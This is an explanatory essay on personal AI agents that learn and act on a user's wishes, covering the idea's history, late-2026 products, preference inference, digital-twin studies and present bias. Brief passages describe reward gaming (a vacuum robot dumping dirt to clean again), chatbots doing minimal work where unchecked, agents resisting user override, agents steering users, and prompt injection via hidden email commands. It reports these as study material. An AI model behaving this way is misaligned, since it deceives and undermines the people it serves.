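# Personal AI agents that model and fulfil a person's wishes, and the conflicts between them

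## What is a personal agent that acts as a cognitive exoskeleton?

A personal agent is an AI system that acts for one person, based on a model of that person's wishes. Some writers call it a "cognitive exoskeleton". A powered exoskeleton adds to its wearer's strength while the wearer controls the movement. Similarly, a cognitive exoskeleton would add to a person's memory, attention and working hours while the person still chooses the goals.

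Imagine that Ana is looking for a flat. She has never written down what she wants, but her agent has inferred from her messages and the listings she skipped that she wants somewhere quiet and close to work. At two in the morning, while Ana is asleep, a landlord lists such a flat. Her agent fills in the form, attaches her payslips and applies. Ben works in the next street, and twenty minutes later his agent applies for the same flat. Both agents understood their users correctly and did what those users would have asked for, but the landlord has only one flat to let.

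A *user*, such as Ana or Ben, is the person a personal agent acts for (lawyers and economists say "principal"). A *counterpart* is another person, or that person's agent, that the user's agent deals with. The landlord is a counterpart for Ana's agent, and Ben's agent becomes one too if the two agents start to discuss who should withdraw. An agent's *provider* is the company that builds or runs it.

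A *preference* is a person's ranking of one outcome above another, and a *utility* is a number that represents how highly the person ranks an outcome. Suppose Ana's utilities are 10 for the quiet flat, 6 for a noisy one nearby and 0 for no flat. If her agent only has to pick the best available option, only the order of the numbers matters. When there is risk, the gaps between them matter too. Suppose Ana can have the noisy flat if she signs today, but will end up with no flat if she turns it down and the quiet one goes to someone else. If her chance of getting the quiet flat is *p*, holding out has an average utility of 10*p*, compared with a certain 6, so she should hold out only if *p* is above 0.6. If her utility for the noisy flat were 9, *p* would have to be above 0.9. Her ranking is the same in both cases, so an agent that knows only her ranking could make the wrong choice. The numbers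 also don't show whether a 10 for Ana is more or less than a 10 for Ben.

Agents differ in how much they do without a request. One that obeys instructions applies for a particular flat only when Ana tells it to. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) described a product mostly of this kind, with examples such as a request to plan and buy the ingredients of a Japanese breakfast for four. An agent that predicts wishes shows Ana the flat because it predicts she would like it. An agent that also acts on its predictions applies for the flat without asking her. If the prediction is wrong, Ana can ignore a listing she was shown, but she may lose a deposit if the agent has already applied.

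### Where the idea came from

The idea has no single inventor, but one strand of it comes from science fiction. Anders Sandberg's *Post-Human Design* (2021) traces the word "exoself" to Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), where it means the supervisory software that supplies a digital mind with information, monitors its state and can change that state. Ron Hale-Evans borrowed the idea for *Mind Performance Hacks*, a 2006 book of mental techniques. He wished for a "mental exoskeleton" that he could set up today so that he would be less lazy tomorrow. He managed to build a system of index cards and a periodic alarm, which he compared to a child's crayon drawing of an exoself. The exoskeleton he wished for would enforce what he wanted when he set it up, even though he would want something different the next day.

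Sandberg himself widened the term "exoself" to cover any system that cooperates with the self and extends a person's mind or body, including clocks, a motorcyclist's leathers and Wikipedia. At a conference in Beijing in 2006, he found that Chinese censorship had blocked Wikipedia and realised how constantly and unconsciously he had been looking things up. His experience illustrates how easily people can stop noticing such an extension, and that somebody else may be able to switch it off. But the definition is too wide to distinguish a personal agent, which models what its user wants, from a watch, which extends its wearer's sense of time without any such model.

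The model of the user came from engineers. Sandberg's forerunners include Vannevar Bush, who in 1945 imagined a machine to supplement a person's memory, J. C. R. Licklider, who in 1960 proposed a close coupling of human brains and computers, and Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 wrote about augmenting the human intellect. In the 1990s Thad Starner, who wore a computer in daily life, described a "remembrance agent" that would search a person's own files for anything relevant to the present situation. He expected it to learn its user's preferences over a lifetime of use.

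Research on delegation in the 2000s examined what a software assistant should do with the tasks people give it. *A Cognitive Framework for Delegation to an Assistive User Agent* (Myers and Yorke-Smith, 2005) builds on a standard design in which a program keeps separate track of its beliefs, its desires and the intentions it has committed to. The user can delegate tasks and also give "advice", meaning guidance and preferences about how the agent should carry them out. Even a single user's tasks can be inconsistent, infeasible or both, so the agent needs a way to decide which goals to adopt and when to revise a commitment.

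Open Law Lab's *Cognitive Exoskeletons for Data-Enabled Decision-Making* (2015) records Bill Casebeer's suggestion at the Gruter Institute that "cognitive exoskeletons" could help people make complex decisions by sensing data, learning their behaviour and preferences, and serving as a filter and companion. Casebeer's exoskeleton would have found Ana the flat and perhaps advised her to take it, but the piece does not mention applying on her behalf.

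What the user gives up depends on their relationship with the agent. In The Technium's *Quiet, My Exoself*, the writer Kevin Kelly narrows "exoself" to an always-on AI that knows its user better than almost any human could, and he imagines four ways of living with one. It might be a twin that thinks as the user does, a guardian whose judgment the user often defers to, a hired counsellor, or a friend that models the person the user would like to be. Kelly says these can overlap, but the differences matter when the user and agent disagree. The user would overrule a counsellor but may well give way to a guardian, and a perfect twin should never disagree with the user at all.

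### Guardian Angels

The fullest recent statement of the idea is Gwern Branwen's *Guardian Angels* (2026). Despite the name, Branwen's proposal is closer to Kelly's twin than to Kelly's guardian. Each user would have their own large language model (the kind of text-predicting system behind ChatGPT), which would keep training on that user's emails, notes and answers to questions until it could emulate their personality, values and preferences. The user would then decide what is worth doing, as a company's board does, and the twin would do it or oversee many lesser agents that did.

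Economists call it a principal-agent problem when someone who acts for you has aims of their own. The usual remedies are contracts, monitoring and pay. Branwen proposes making the two parties nearly the same, so they have little to disagree about. He claims only that this "weakly" solves the problem.

His case against generic chatbots starts with money. Their owners earn from subscriptions and advertising, and in his view they stand to earn far more by replacing workers than by helping them. A programmer who reviews the output of ten AI instances is a bottleneck, and ten thousand instances with no reviewer would be worth more. (How far a provider's interests should worry a user is a matter of loyalty, and a large one.)

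Branwen also objects to how companies make chatbots. They finish the training by rewarding answers that human raters like, which he says pushes every model towards the same inoffensive, average personality. He mentions researchers who found that people disagreed about simple summaries up to 35 per cent of the time, and who took this as a reason to use a model in place of the raters. Branwen thinks a personal system should learn those disagreements. He also complains that chatbots do as little as possible wherever nobody can check the answer, that they can't take in enough text at once to cover a person's life, and that they don't learn permanently. Time spent correcting one is mostly wasted, because the corrections never reach the underlying model.

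A chatbot will follow anyone's instructions, so an attacker who hides a command in an email can sometimes get it to obey. Branwen speculates that a twin would be much harder to hijack, because it would treat the email as Ana would, as something to read. But people are sometimes fooled by what they read, so an accurate twin might be too.

People fall for such emails, and a faithful copy of a gullible person would presumably be gullible too. Branwen starts from the example of a great-aunt who stopped trusting herself to answer the telephone, and from his fear that he will soon be in her position. To help people like her, the twin would have to reproduce the user's values but have better judgment, which is harder to build than a copy.

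He does not want the twin to run unattended. It should ask many questions at first, then fewer, until it asks the user only a few hard ones each day. He considers an agent that never asks untrustworthy. He also sets three principles: the twin must amplify its user rather than replace them, it may steer the user only in ways that derive from the user, and it should help the user develop their ideals and become more fully themselves. The third principle is hard to reconcile with emulation, because a model of Ana as she is today does not obviously show which of her possible future selves the twin should help along.

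This is still a design and an argument, with no results yet. In summer 2026 Branwen was exploring a first prototype, to be trained on about a gigabyte of his own writing. One test he had in mind was whether it could turn a single sentence into an essay he would publish unedited. He thinks designers should plan for a running cost above $1,000 a month. He has also founded a startup to build guardian angels, so he has a stake in the idea.

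He writes that guardian angels cannot solve the larger problems of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, but can help individuals as one layer of a wider defence. He sets aside the question of what is good when everyone disagrees, because the agent can ask its user. That makes the problem easier for a single user, but if Ana's agent asks Ana who should have the flat, and Ben's agent asks Ben, the agents will get different answers.

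### What people can use in late 2026

The agents on sale are more limited than Branwen's twin, but they already do much of what Ana's agent did. Meta launched Muse in the United States in September 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user, for example to sell a car for more or lower a bill. It remembers details the user mentioned only once, makes suggestions unprompted and keeps working after the user closes the app. It asks before it sends an email or makes a purchase, although Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop, send emails* notes that it can finish "low-risk" tasks without approval. Since November it has also been able to make phone calls, but only for paying subscribers, according to Bell's *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (2026).

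OpenAI's rival product is called dots. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, which announced their worldwide release on the ChatGPT Plus plan on 2 December 2026, says that dots learn what matters to a user and "find ways to help before you ask". In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot notices that a television the user bought has dropped in price, checks the shop's policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. In another, it watches for apartments that match the user's budget and preferences. Users can set rules for which actions a dot may take alone, which need approval and which it may never take, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI's Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026).

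Google has made its own agent, Gemini Tasks, free in more than 190 countries and territories, though not in the European Union. According to GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini* (2026), the agent can log in to a utility's website, with permission, to find out why an electricity bill was so high, and can find a product and a discount code and prepare the purchase for the user to confirm.

The products of late 2026 predict what users want without being asked and do a lot of preparatory work based on those predictions, but they mostly ask permission before spending money or writing to other people. It is harder to judge how well they do this, because most descriptions of them come from the companies that make them. ChannelNews' *Meta's New Muse AI Agent Can Send Emails, Make Payments & Shop* cites a Reuters report that Meta delayed Muse after employees testing it found security flaws, unreliable behaviour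 and safeguards that could fail. Meta replied that Muse had reached the minimum safety threshold for release, but acknowledged that it would still make mistakes.

The story of the flat is realistic if Ana and Ben each have one of these agents. Two difficulties remain, and better engineering helps much more with the first than with the second. The first is working out what Ana wants. Her agent inferred from the listings she skipped that she likes quiet, but she may have skipped them because of the rent. She may also want quiet this month and company by the spring, or she might decide on reflection that she would rather leave the city. More data and better questions would help with at least some of that. The second difficulty is that Ben wants the same flat, and he and Ana would still be competing for it even if both agents understood their users completely.

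## How does an agent learn what its user wants?

Ana's agent used her messages and the listings she skipped to infer that she likes quiet. It could also have asked her or waited for her to tell it. Every kind of evidence leaves something out, so an agent needs several kinds. It also needs assumptions about how people's behaviour relates to what they want.

### What the evidence reveals and what it misses

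Instructions, such as "Find me a quiet flat near work for under €1,200", are the most direct evidence of what a user wants. But people leave out whatever seems obvious to them, and sometimes they ask for the wrong thing. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt does best by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) distinguishes a person's preferences (what they like in the near term) from their goals in a given situation and their values (the principles they want respected along the way). An instruction usually states a goal and may leave values unstated. Ana never told her agent not to lie about her salary on the application form, because it didn't occur to her that she needed to.

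Interviews fill in some of this background. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The researchers then tested how well a language model could answer survey questions as each person would. In the interviews, people stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, a model can infer without being told that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. But people can only describe themselves as they understand themselves. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may capture the values someone expresses without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

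Past choices show what a person did when they had to give something up. Someone who makes coffee every morning probably wants coffee. But Ana may live in a noisy flat only because she couldn't afford a better one. A choice can also be arbitrary. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that people who have to choose between options they cannot rank will look irrational, because they may pick one today and the other tomorrow. An agent that records each choice as a preference will treat the switch as a mistake, even though the person had no ranking.

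An agent learns from a correction both that it was wrong and what would have been right. If Ana changes "Dear Sir" to "Hi Tom" in a draft to her landlord, the agent learns how she greets him, but it still has to guess whether she would want the same for other landlords. She also corrects only the mistakes she notices, and some of them have already caused harm by then.

Finally, a person's emails, diaries and posts cover years of their life and many subjects nobody would think to ask about. A forum post, *AI that represents you can’t be neutral*, proposes testing how much a model can learn from such a record by giving it the first half of an autobiography and asking it about the second. In the post's one worked example, the model has to identify, from the Japanese writer Yukichi Fukuzawa's point of view, a man who studied naval arts under the Dutch and later helped to prevent a conflict. Given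 only the earlier text or facts from it, the model wrongly named the captain Fukuzawa had served under. When it also had a summary of how Fukuzawa tended to interpret events, it correctly named the second-in-command. This shows that such a summary can help, but one example can't show how often. A commenter objected that people write autobiographies late in life, when they know how everything turned out, so the first half reveals some of the second. A diary would avoid this, though few people keep one for long.

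### Inferring wishes from choices

Computer scientists call it inverse reinforcement learning when a program watches what someone does and works out which utilities would explain it. If the program assumes that people always choose what is best for them, a single slip can rule out the correct explanation. Many researchers therefore use a noisy-choice model, in which people usually choose what they prefer but sometimes don't:

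probability of an action ∝ exp(*b* × utility of the action)

Here exp(*x*) means *e* (about 2.72) to the power *x*, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The number *b* measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If *b* is 0, they choose at random, and if *b* is very large, they almost never pick the worse one.

Suppose Ana's agent doesn't know whether she cares more about quiet or about rent, and gives each a probability of 0.5. This evening she has time to view either a quiet, expensive flat or a noisy, cheap one. If she cares more about quiet, her utilities are 3 for the quiet flat and 1 for the cheap one. If she cares more about rent, they are 1 and 2. She books a viewing of the quiet flat. With *b* = 1, the probability of that choice is:

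- e³ / (e³ + e¹) ≈ 0.88 if she cares more about quiet
- e¹ / (e¹ + e²) ≈ 0.27 if she cares more about rent

Bayes' rule then gives the new probability that she cares more about quiet:

(0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.27) ≈ 0.77

A second, similar choice would raise it to about 0.91. With *b* = 5, the first booking alone would take it above 0.99, which is far too confident if Ana tapped the wrong listing. With *b* = 0, the agent would learn nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a person teaching a robot to navigate a grid, and the robot did best with a value in between. Many preferences led to the same best route, so if the robot expected perfect choices, the route could not show which of those preferences the person had.

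The model also assumes that people's mistakes are random. If a website lists expensive flats first and Ana opens whatever is at the top, each click misleads her agent in the same way, and after ten clicks it will be almost certain that she cares less about price than she really does.

Ana's choices alone also can't put her utilities on the same scale as Ben's, because doubling all her utilities and halving *b* leaves every probability unchanged.

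### When is a question worth asking?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat learning and helping as one problem, now usually called an assistance game. The user and the agent both score points according to the user's utilities, but only the user knows them. The agent starts with a probability for each set of utilities the user might have. As the two act, each sees what the other does, and the agent updates its probabilities. The agent learns to satisfy the user's wants without adopting them as its own, so if it sees Ana making coffee, it should learn to bring her coffee, not to want coffee itself.

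The user in such a game has a reason to teach the agent. In the paper's example, a person makes two items by hand, each a staple or a paperclip, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. If she were working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. But the robot would then conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth only 1.00, but the robot concludes that she likes both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. So a user who understands her agent may behave differently because it is watching, and the agent will misread her if it assumes she is acting as she would alone.

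The agent also has a reason to ask. Suppose Ana's agent can apply for only one of the two flats, and it puts the probability that she cares more about quiet at 0.77. If it applies for the quiet flat, her average utility is 0.77 × 3 + 0.23 × 1 = 2.54. If it asks first and she answers correctly, she gets the right flat either way, and the average is 0.77 × 3 + 0.23 × 2 = 2.77. Asking therefore raises her average utility by 0.23, which is the 0.23 chance that the agent's guess is wrong multiplied by the 1 unit of utility she would lose. The agent should ask her when the interruption would lower her utility by less than that.

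After the second viewing the chance of a mistake falls to 0.09, and the question is worth only 0.09. An agent should therefore ask less as it learns more, but it should still ask when the stakes are high. If Ana's loss from applying for the wrong flat were 20 instead of 1, the same question would be worth 1.8. The agent also needs a way to put Ana's attention on the same scale as her rent, which the calculation does not provide.

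If the agent waits until Ana wakes up to ask her, both flats may be gone. Even if the question doesn't inconvenience her at all, waiting to ask is better only if the chance of losing both flats is below about 8 per cent. The risk could easily be higher when agents like Ben's apply within twenty minutes, so competition gives each agent a reason to consult its user less.

Benavoli and colleagues discuss a related game in which the agent can act, do nothing, or propose an action and let the user stop it. If the user always chose rationally, letting them decide would never make the agent worse off, so it would always defer. Real users make mistakes, and an agent that is sure of what they want has less reason to let them overrule it. Benavoli and colleagues prove that, with such users, an agent will stay under supervision only if it tracks its uncertainty about their utilities instead of relying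 on a single best guess.

*AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that earlier work on these games mostly considered ten or fewer possible goals, whereas its own environment has about 10^400. A recent version of the game, in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), still assumes that the person knows their own objective from the start. That is a strong assumption about someone choosing where to live, whose answer may change from month to month.

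### How language-model agents do it today

A language model can be personalised without a list of possible utilities. The simplest way is to store short notes about the user and add them to the model's prompt. In *Guardian Angels*, Branwen dismisses these notes as records of simple facts such as "lives in San Francisco". A more elaborate agent searches the user's files for relevant passages and adds those too, but it has to know what to look for. If Ana once told her sister that damp walls bring on her asthma, a search for "flat" or "rent" will miss it.

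Short notes may be better than Branwen suggests, at least for answering questionnaires. In a later revision of their study, Park and colleagues randomly removed 80 per cent of each interview, and the share of survey answers the model got right fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. When they replaced the transcripts with bullet points, the share was 68.7 per cent, so the model's accuracy came mostly from the facts in the interviews and little from the person's way of talking.

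Developers can also fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on the user's data, as Branwen plans to do. He acknowledges that models often use a fact less well after training on it than when it is in the prompt. He thinks this is because training links the fact to one particular wording, so the model fails to recall it when asked about it in a different way. He proposes having the model rewrite each document in several ways and quiz itself on it, then training the model on the result.

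With continual updating, the agent would train a little after every message or correction, so Ana wouldn't have to correct the same mistake twice. A model can forget old abilities as it learns new things, but Branwen considers this problem largely solved for big models, provided developers mix in some older training data.

An agent can also choose which questions to ask. It learns most from those whose answers it can't predict, and one way to find them is to train several copies of the model slightly differently and see where their predictions differ. Branwen uses a prompt that makes a model draft many questions, write several possible answers to each, and ask the most interesting question. If Ana's maximum rent lies within a €1,000 range, ten yes-or-no questions that each halve the range will find it to within about a euro. Waiting for listings that happen to be near her limit would take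 far longer.

### How well does it work?

Researchers have mostly tested this with "digital twins", language models that answer questions as a particular person would. The usual starting point is a 2024 study by Park and colleagues, which gave a model each participant's two-hour interview and asked it 177 questions from the General Social Survey, an American survey of attitudes and behaviour. The twins chose the participant's own answer 69 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for random guessing. The participants repeated their own answers 81 per cent of the time when they retook the survey two weeks later. Dividing 69 by 81 gives the study's headline figure of 85 per cent. Twins given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 71 per cent on the same scale, 14 points lower than those given the interview.

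As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out, the 85 per cent covers only recorded answers to questionnaires and tasks. Nobody judged the twins in live conversation or followed them over time, and no friends or relatives checked them.

Another set of twins came from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of 2,058 Americans who each answered about 500 questions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives their accuracy as about 72 per cent, or 88 per cent of the participants' own consistency. The original test did not compare these twins with ones built only from demographic facts, though their result seems slightly better than that from the interviews.

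Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the people in the dataset back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. Accuracy here depends on how close the twin's answer is to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.83. The correlation measures whether the twins of people who gave higher answers also gave higher answers than other twins.

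| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Almost all of the accuracy came from general patterns in how people answer. The 500 answers made the twins somewhat better at telling one person from another, but hardly any better at predicting what a given person would say. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own. The twins also showed knowledge their humans lacked. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views, so a personal agent with the same faults would be much more accurate for some users than for others.

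Peng and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1, and newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall. The revised study by Park and colleagues, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, is more encouraging. Its twins matched people's survey answers 60.4 per cent of the time when given demographic facts, 69.4 per cent with the interview, and 72.8 per cent with the interview and other survey answers. A smaller model fine-tuned on participants' responses reached 75.2 per cent, while people matched their own answers 79.5 per cent of the time. Twins with the interview and survey data also resembled the person they modelled more than they resembled a generic model, the opposite of what Peng and colleagues had found. Some of the difference may come from the questions, since many of the studies in Peng and colleagues' test were new and the General Social Survey is not. The interview-only score is barely higher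 than it was in 2024 with an older model. The two versions aren't exactly comparable, but the extra data seems to have helped more than the newer model did.

The twins did much worse at predicting what people do with money. Participants played five games for real stakes, including one in which a player decides how much of a sum to give to someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins with interview and survey data missed the person's choice by 0.29 on average, slightly more than twins with only demographic facts (0.27) or a prediction of the average choice for everybody (0.28). When people played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues attribute the failure to the twins' choices being too calculating and self-interested. This matters because much of a personal agent's job is spending money and dealing with other people.

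Personal agents will also rely more on everyday writing than on two-hour interviews. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models people's Facebook posts and had them answer a 60-question personality test as each person would. The posts did not consistently make the models' answers more accurate, and longer samples did not reliably reduce the errors. The models often failed to identify people with unusually high or low scores. The study tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Gemma and Mistral, so a current model might get more out of the same posts. Or Facebook posts may not contain much information about what the test measures.

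CIP has proposed a harder test, which an agent passes if its user can't tell its decisions from the ones they would have made. In the less ambitious evaluations it has described so far, models predict the answers of demographic groups.

### What behaviour cannot reveal

More data and better models should raise these scores, but an agent could predict everything Ana does and still not know what she wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) explain a person's behaviour by combining a reward function, which plays the same role as utilities, with a "planner", which turns those utilities into actions and contains all of the person's skill, biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching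 for longer can't help.

Suppose Ana pays an extra €200 a month for a quiet flat. She may want quiet and be good at getting what she wants, or she may hate quiet and always choose the worst option for herself. We can build the second explanation from the first by reversing all her utilities and also the planner that turns them into choices, so that the new planner treats any set of wants as the first would have treated the opposite set. The two reversals cancel out, so both versions of Ana make the same choice in every situation, but an agent that believed the second would try to find her a noisy flat.

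Nobody would believe the second version, but it is about as simple as the first by Armstrong and Mindermann's measure, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The reversals take only a few extra characters. Some useless explanations are among the simplest of all, such as that Ana always wants to do exactly what she does, which would mean she never makes a mistake. A sensible explanation might be that she wants quiet but lets the first price she sees affect how much she will pay. This is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong the effect is and when it occurs. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the results about reversed and useless explanations for any reasonable programming language, but they only conjecture, with supporting arguments, that sensible explanations are longer.

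Yet people work out what others want all the time, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation, and hope that a few modest ones would also be enough for a machine. The noisy-choice model already assumes that people do at least as well as chance at getting what they want, because it doesn't allow *b* to be negative. Only this rule excludes the Ana who hates quiet. She fits the data perfectly with *b* = −1, because *b* × utility stays the same when *b* and all the utilities change sign. Another useful assumption might be that someone who calmly describes a past choice as a mistake is usually right.

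The agent can't avoid such assumptions by asking Ana, because her answers are behaviour too, and it has to assume she is sincere and knows what she is talking about. Language models presumably pick up many of these assumptions from human writing, which is full of people explaining why other people did things. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways. If Ana turns down a better flat to stay near her parents, one agent might treat her choice as a bias to correct and another as a sign of what she wants most.

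## What does a person want now, if the answer keeps changing?

Armstrong and Mindermann's rival explanations of Ana differ on what she wants, but in each she has one fixed set of wants, which real people may not have. A *present wish* is what a person would choose or ask for now, as they are. A personal agent doesn't have to imagine a wiser Ana to work out her present wish, but the task can still be difficult. What she would ask for is often different from what she would choose, and both may change by tomorrow, sometimes because of the agent.

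### Words, choices and satisfaction

Suppose Ana tells her agent to show her less news. Over the next week she opens more news stories than before, which suggests she wants more, but most evenings she feels worse for having read them. Her mood this week supports her request, though in the week of an election she might be glad to have followed every development.

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, observed this conflict among American social media users aged 18 to 24. They gave participants one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react as they normally would. Participants then saw eight other posts from the same kinds of source and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources but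 engaged with them no more than with unreliable ones. The study included only 20 people and excluded those who showed no such gap, so we can't use the result to estimate how common the gap is.

A larger test supports the same conclusion. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed. The algorithm amplified hostile tweets that users said made them feel worse about their political opponents, and users did not prefer the political tweets it picked. When the researchers ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, the feed became less angry, but it may also have shown people more of what they already believed.

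People's stated interests are a useful but incomplete guide to what they want. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) found that 77 per cent of 698 users had included the news category they clicked most among their stated interests, though they also clicked well beyond those interests. How people are asked seems to matter too. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48 per cent of participants preferred a feed based on an interview with them, while 29 per cent preferred the baseline feed. A structured manual method did barely better than the baseline, at 33 per cent to 28.

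*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that a company could misjudge what its users want even if it only wanted them to be happy, and not to profit from their attention. The paper compares such a company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping somebody would take the bowl away. In the paper's model, a person's impulsive self moves on to the next item whenever the current one is tempting enough. Otherwise, their thoughtful self decides whether to continue.

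Suppose Ana wants to read five news stories on average, each worth 2 to her, and every story takes time she values at 1. Once she has had enough, there is a probability *p* after each story that she gets pulled into another, which is worth nothing to her. On average she will read *p*/(1 − *p*) unwanted stories.

- If *p* = 0.5, she reads 1 unwanted story. The session lasts 6 stories, and she gains 5 × (2 − 1) − 1 = 4.
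- If *p* = 0.9, she reads 9 unwanted stories. The session lasts 14 stories, and she loses 4, because 5 × (2 − 1) − 9 = −4.

An agent that measured success by the number of stories would rate itself more than twice as useful as before. But Ana's thoughtful self also decides whether to open the app, so she may eventually delete it even while her clicks suggest that she loves it.

This is a reason to trust Ana's words over her clicks when she clicks quickly and without thinking. But people also like to give respectable answers. Ana may tell her agent she wants less news because she thinks a sensible person would. Kim and colleagues had participants design a feed for an imagined person partly to reduce this problem.

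### Monday's plan and Tuesday's excuse

Suppose Ana always says exactly what she wants and acts on it. Her agent can book her a Tuesday exercise class, which would take 6 units of effort that day and give her 8 units of wellbeing on Wednesday. Like many people, she gives extra weight to today, so anything later counts for only 0.6 of its full value.

On Monday, the class is worth 0.6 × (8 − 6) = 1.2 to her, so she asks the agent to book it.

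On Tuesday, it is worth 0.6 × 8 − 6 = −1.2, so she asks the agent to cancel.

Ana has learned nothing new about the class overnight. On Monday the effort and the benefit are both in the future, so she discounts both, but on Tuesday she discounts only the benefit. Economists call this *present bias*. Ordinary impatience would not change her mind. If she multiplied the value of everything by 0.9 for each day she had to wait, the class would be worth 1.08 on Monday and 1.2 on Tuesday, and she would go.

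Which Ana should the agent serve? If it serves Monday's, it could help her keep to the plan by arranging a cancellation fee. A fee charged on Tuesday would have to lower her utility by more than 1.2. If she were billed on Wednesday, the fee would have to be above 2, because on Tuesday she would discount the fee too. Monday's Ana would happily agree, because she expects to attend and never pay it. Hale-Evans wanted this kind of help from his exoself. But Tuesday's Ana may have a cold that raises the effort to 10. Monday's Ana wouldn't have wanted her to go in that case either, so an agent that enforces plans has to tell whether she has a cold or is making an excuse.

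*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a harder case. To protect her health, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. She had expected to change her mind and had told the assistant what to do if she did, so it must disobey either her earlier instruction or her later one.

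Kleinberg and colleagues treat the thoughtful, long-run self as the real person. That seems right for someone who eats more crisps than they meant to, but it is less obvious for someone who plans to work every evening and keeps going out with friends instead. Their evenings out may be a better guide to what they value than the plan. Counting how many of a person's past, present and future selves favour a choice doesn't settle the matter either. Ana's Monday self wants to go to Tuesday's class and her Wednesday self will be glad she went, but only her Tuesday self has to do the exercise. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) adds that any such count treats a person as a series of separate selves and ignores whatever makes them one person.

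### Options that a person cannot rank

Even at a single moment, the answer can depend on how the question is worded. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (2018), a dialogue between imaginary technology executives, points out that people may prefer different options depending on whether the options are described as losses or gains. Suppose Ana can have a quiet flat for €1,200 or a noisy one for €1,150. Her agent could start with the noisy flat and ask if she would pay €50 more for quiet, or start with the quiet one and ask if she would give up quiet to save €50. If losses matter more to her than gains, she may say no in either case and get whichever flat the agent started with.

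She might also say no both times because she has no ranking of the two flats. Her preferences are *incomplete* if, for some pair of options, she neither prefers one nor finds them equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. They cite experiments which found that some people have incomplete preferences.

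A small improvement can show whether two options are equal or unranked. Suppose Ana can't decide between a job in Lisbon and staying near her parents, and the Lisbon employer offers another €100 a year. She prefers the improved offer to the original but is just as stuck as before. If she had valued the two options equally, the extra money would have settled it. No single set of utilities can describe this, because staying would need the same number as both offers, while the improved offer needs a higher number than the original.

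An agent that stores one number for each option will assign numbers even if the person has no settled preference. Perhaps Ana once opened an advertisement for flats in Lisbon, so the agent gives Lisbon 7.1 and staying 7.0. It then shows her more jobs in Lisbon and answers recruiters there promptly, while local vacancies expire. Together, these small steps could move her to another country because of one click. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn about systems that steer people towards careers in this way before they have formed any preference. Benavoli and colleagues note the same defect in the usual method of training chatbots, in which human raters must choose the better of two answers and can't reply that they are unable to compare them.

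A better design would keep several scores. Suppose staying scores 9 for family and 4 for career, and Lisbon scores 3 and 9. The agent would treat one option as better only if it scored higher on at least one score and lower on none. If the extra €100 raised Lisbon's career score to 9.1, the improved offer would beat the original, but neither would beat staying. That matches what Ana thinks, so the agent would leave the decision to her. But an agent that kept twenty scores could rank very few options, and Ana would have to decide almost everything herself.

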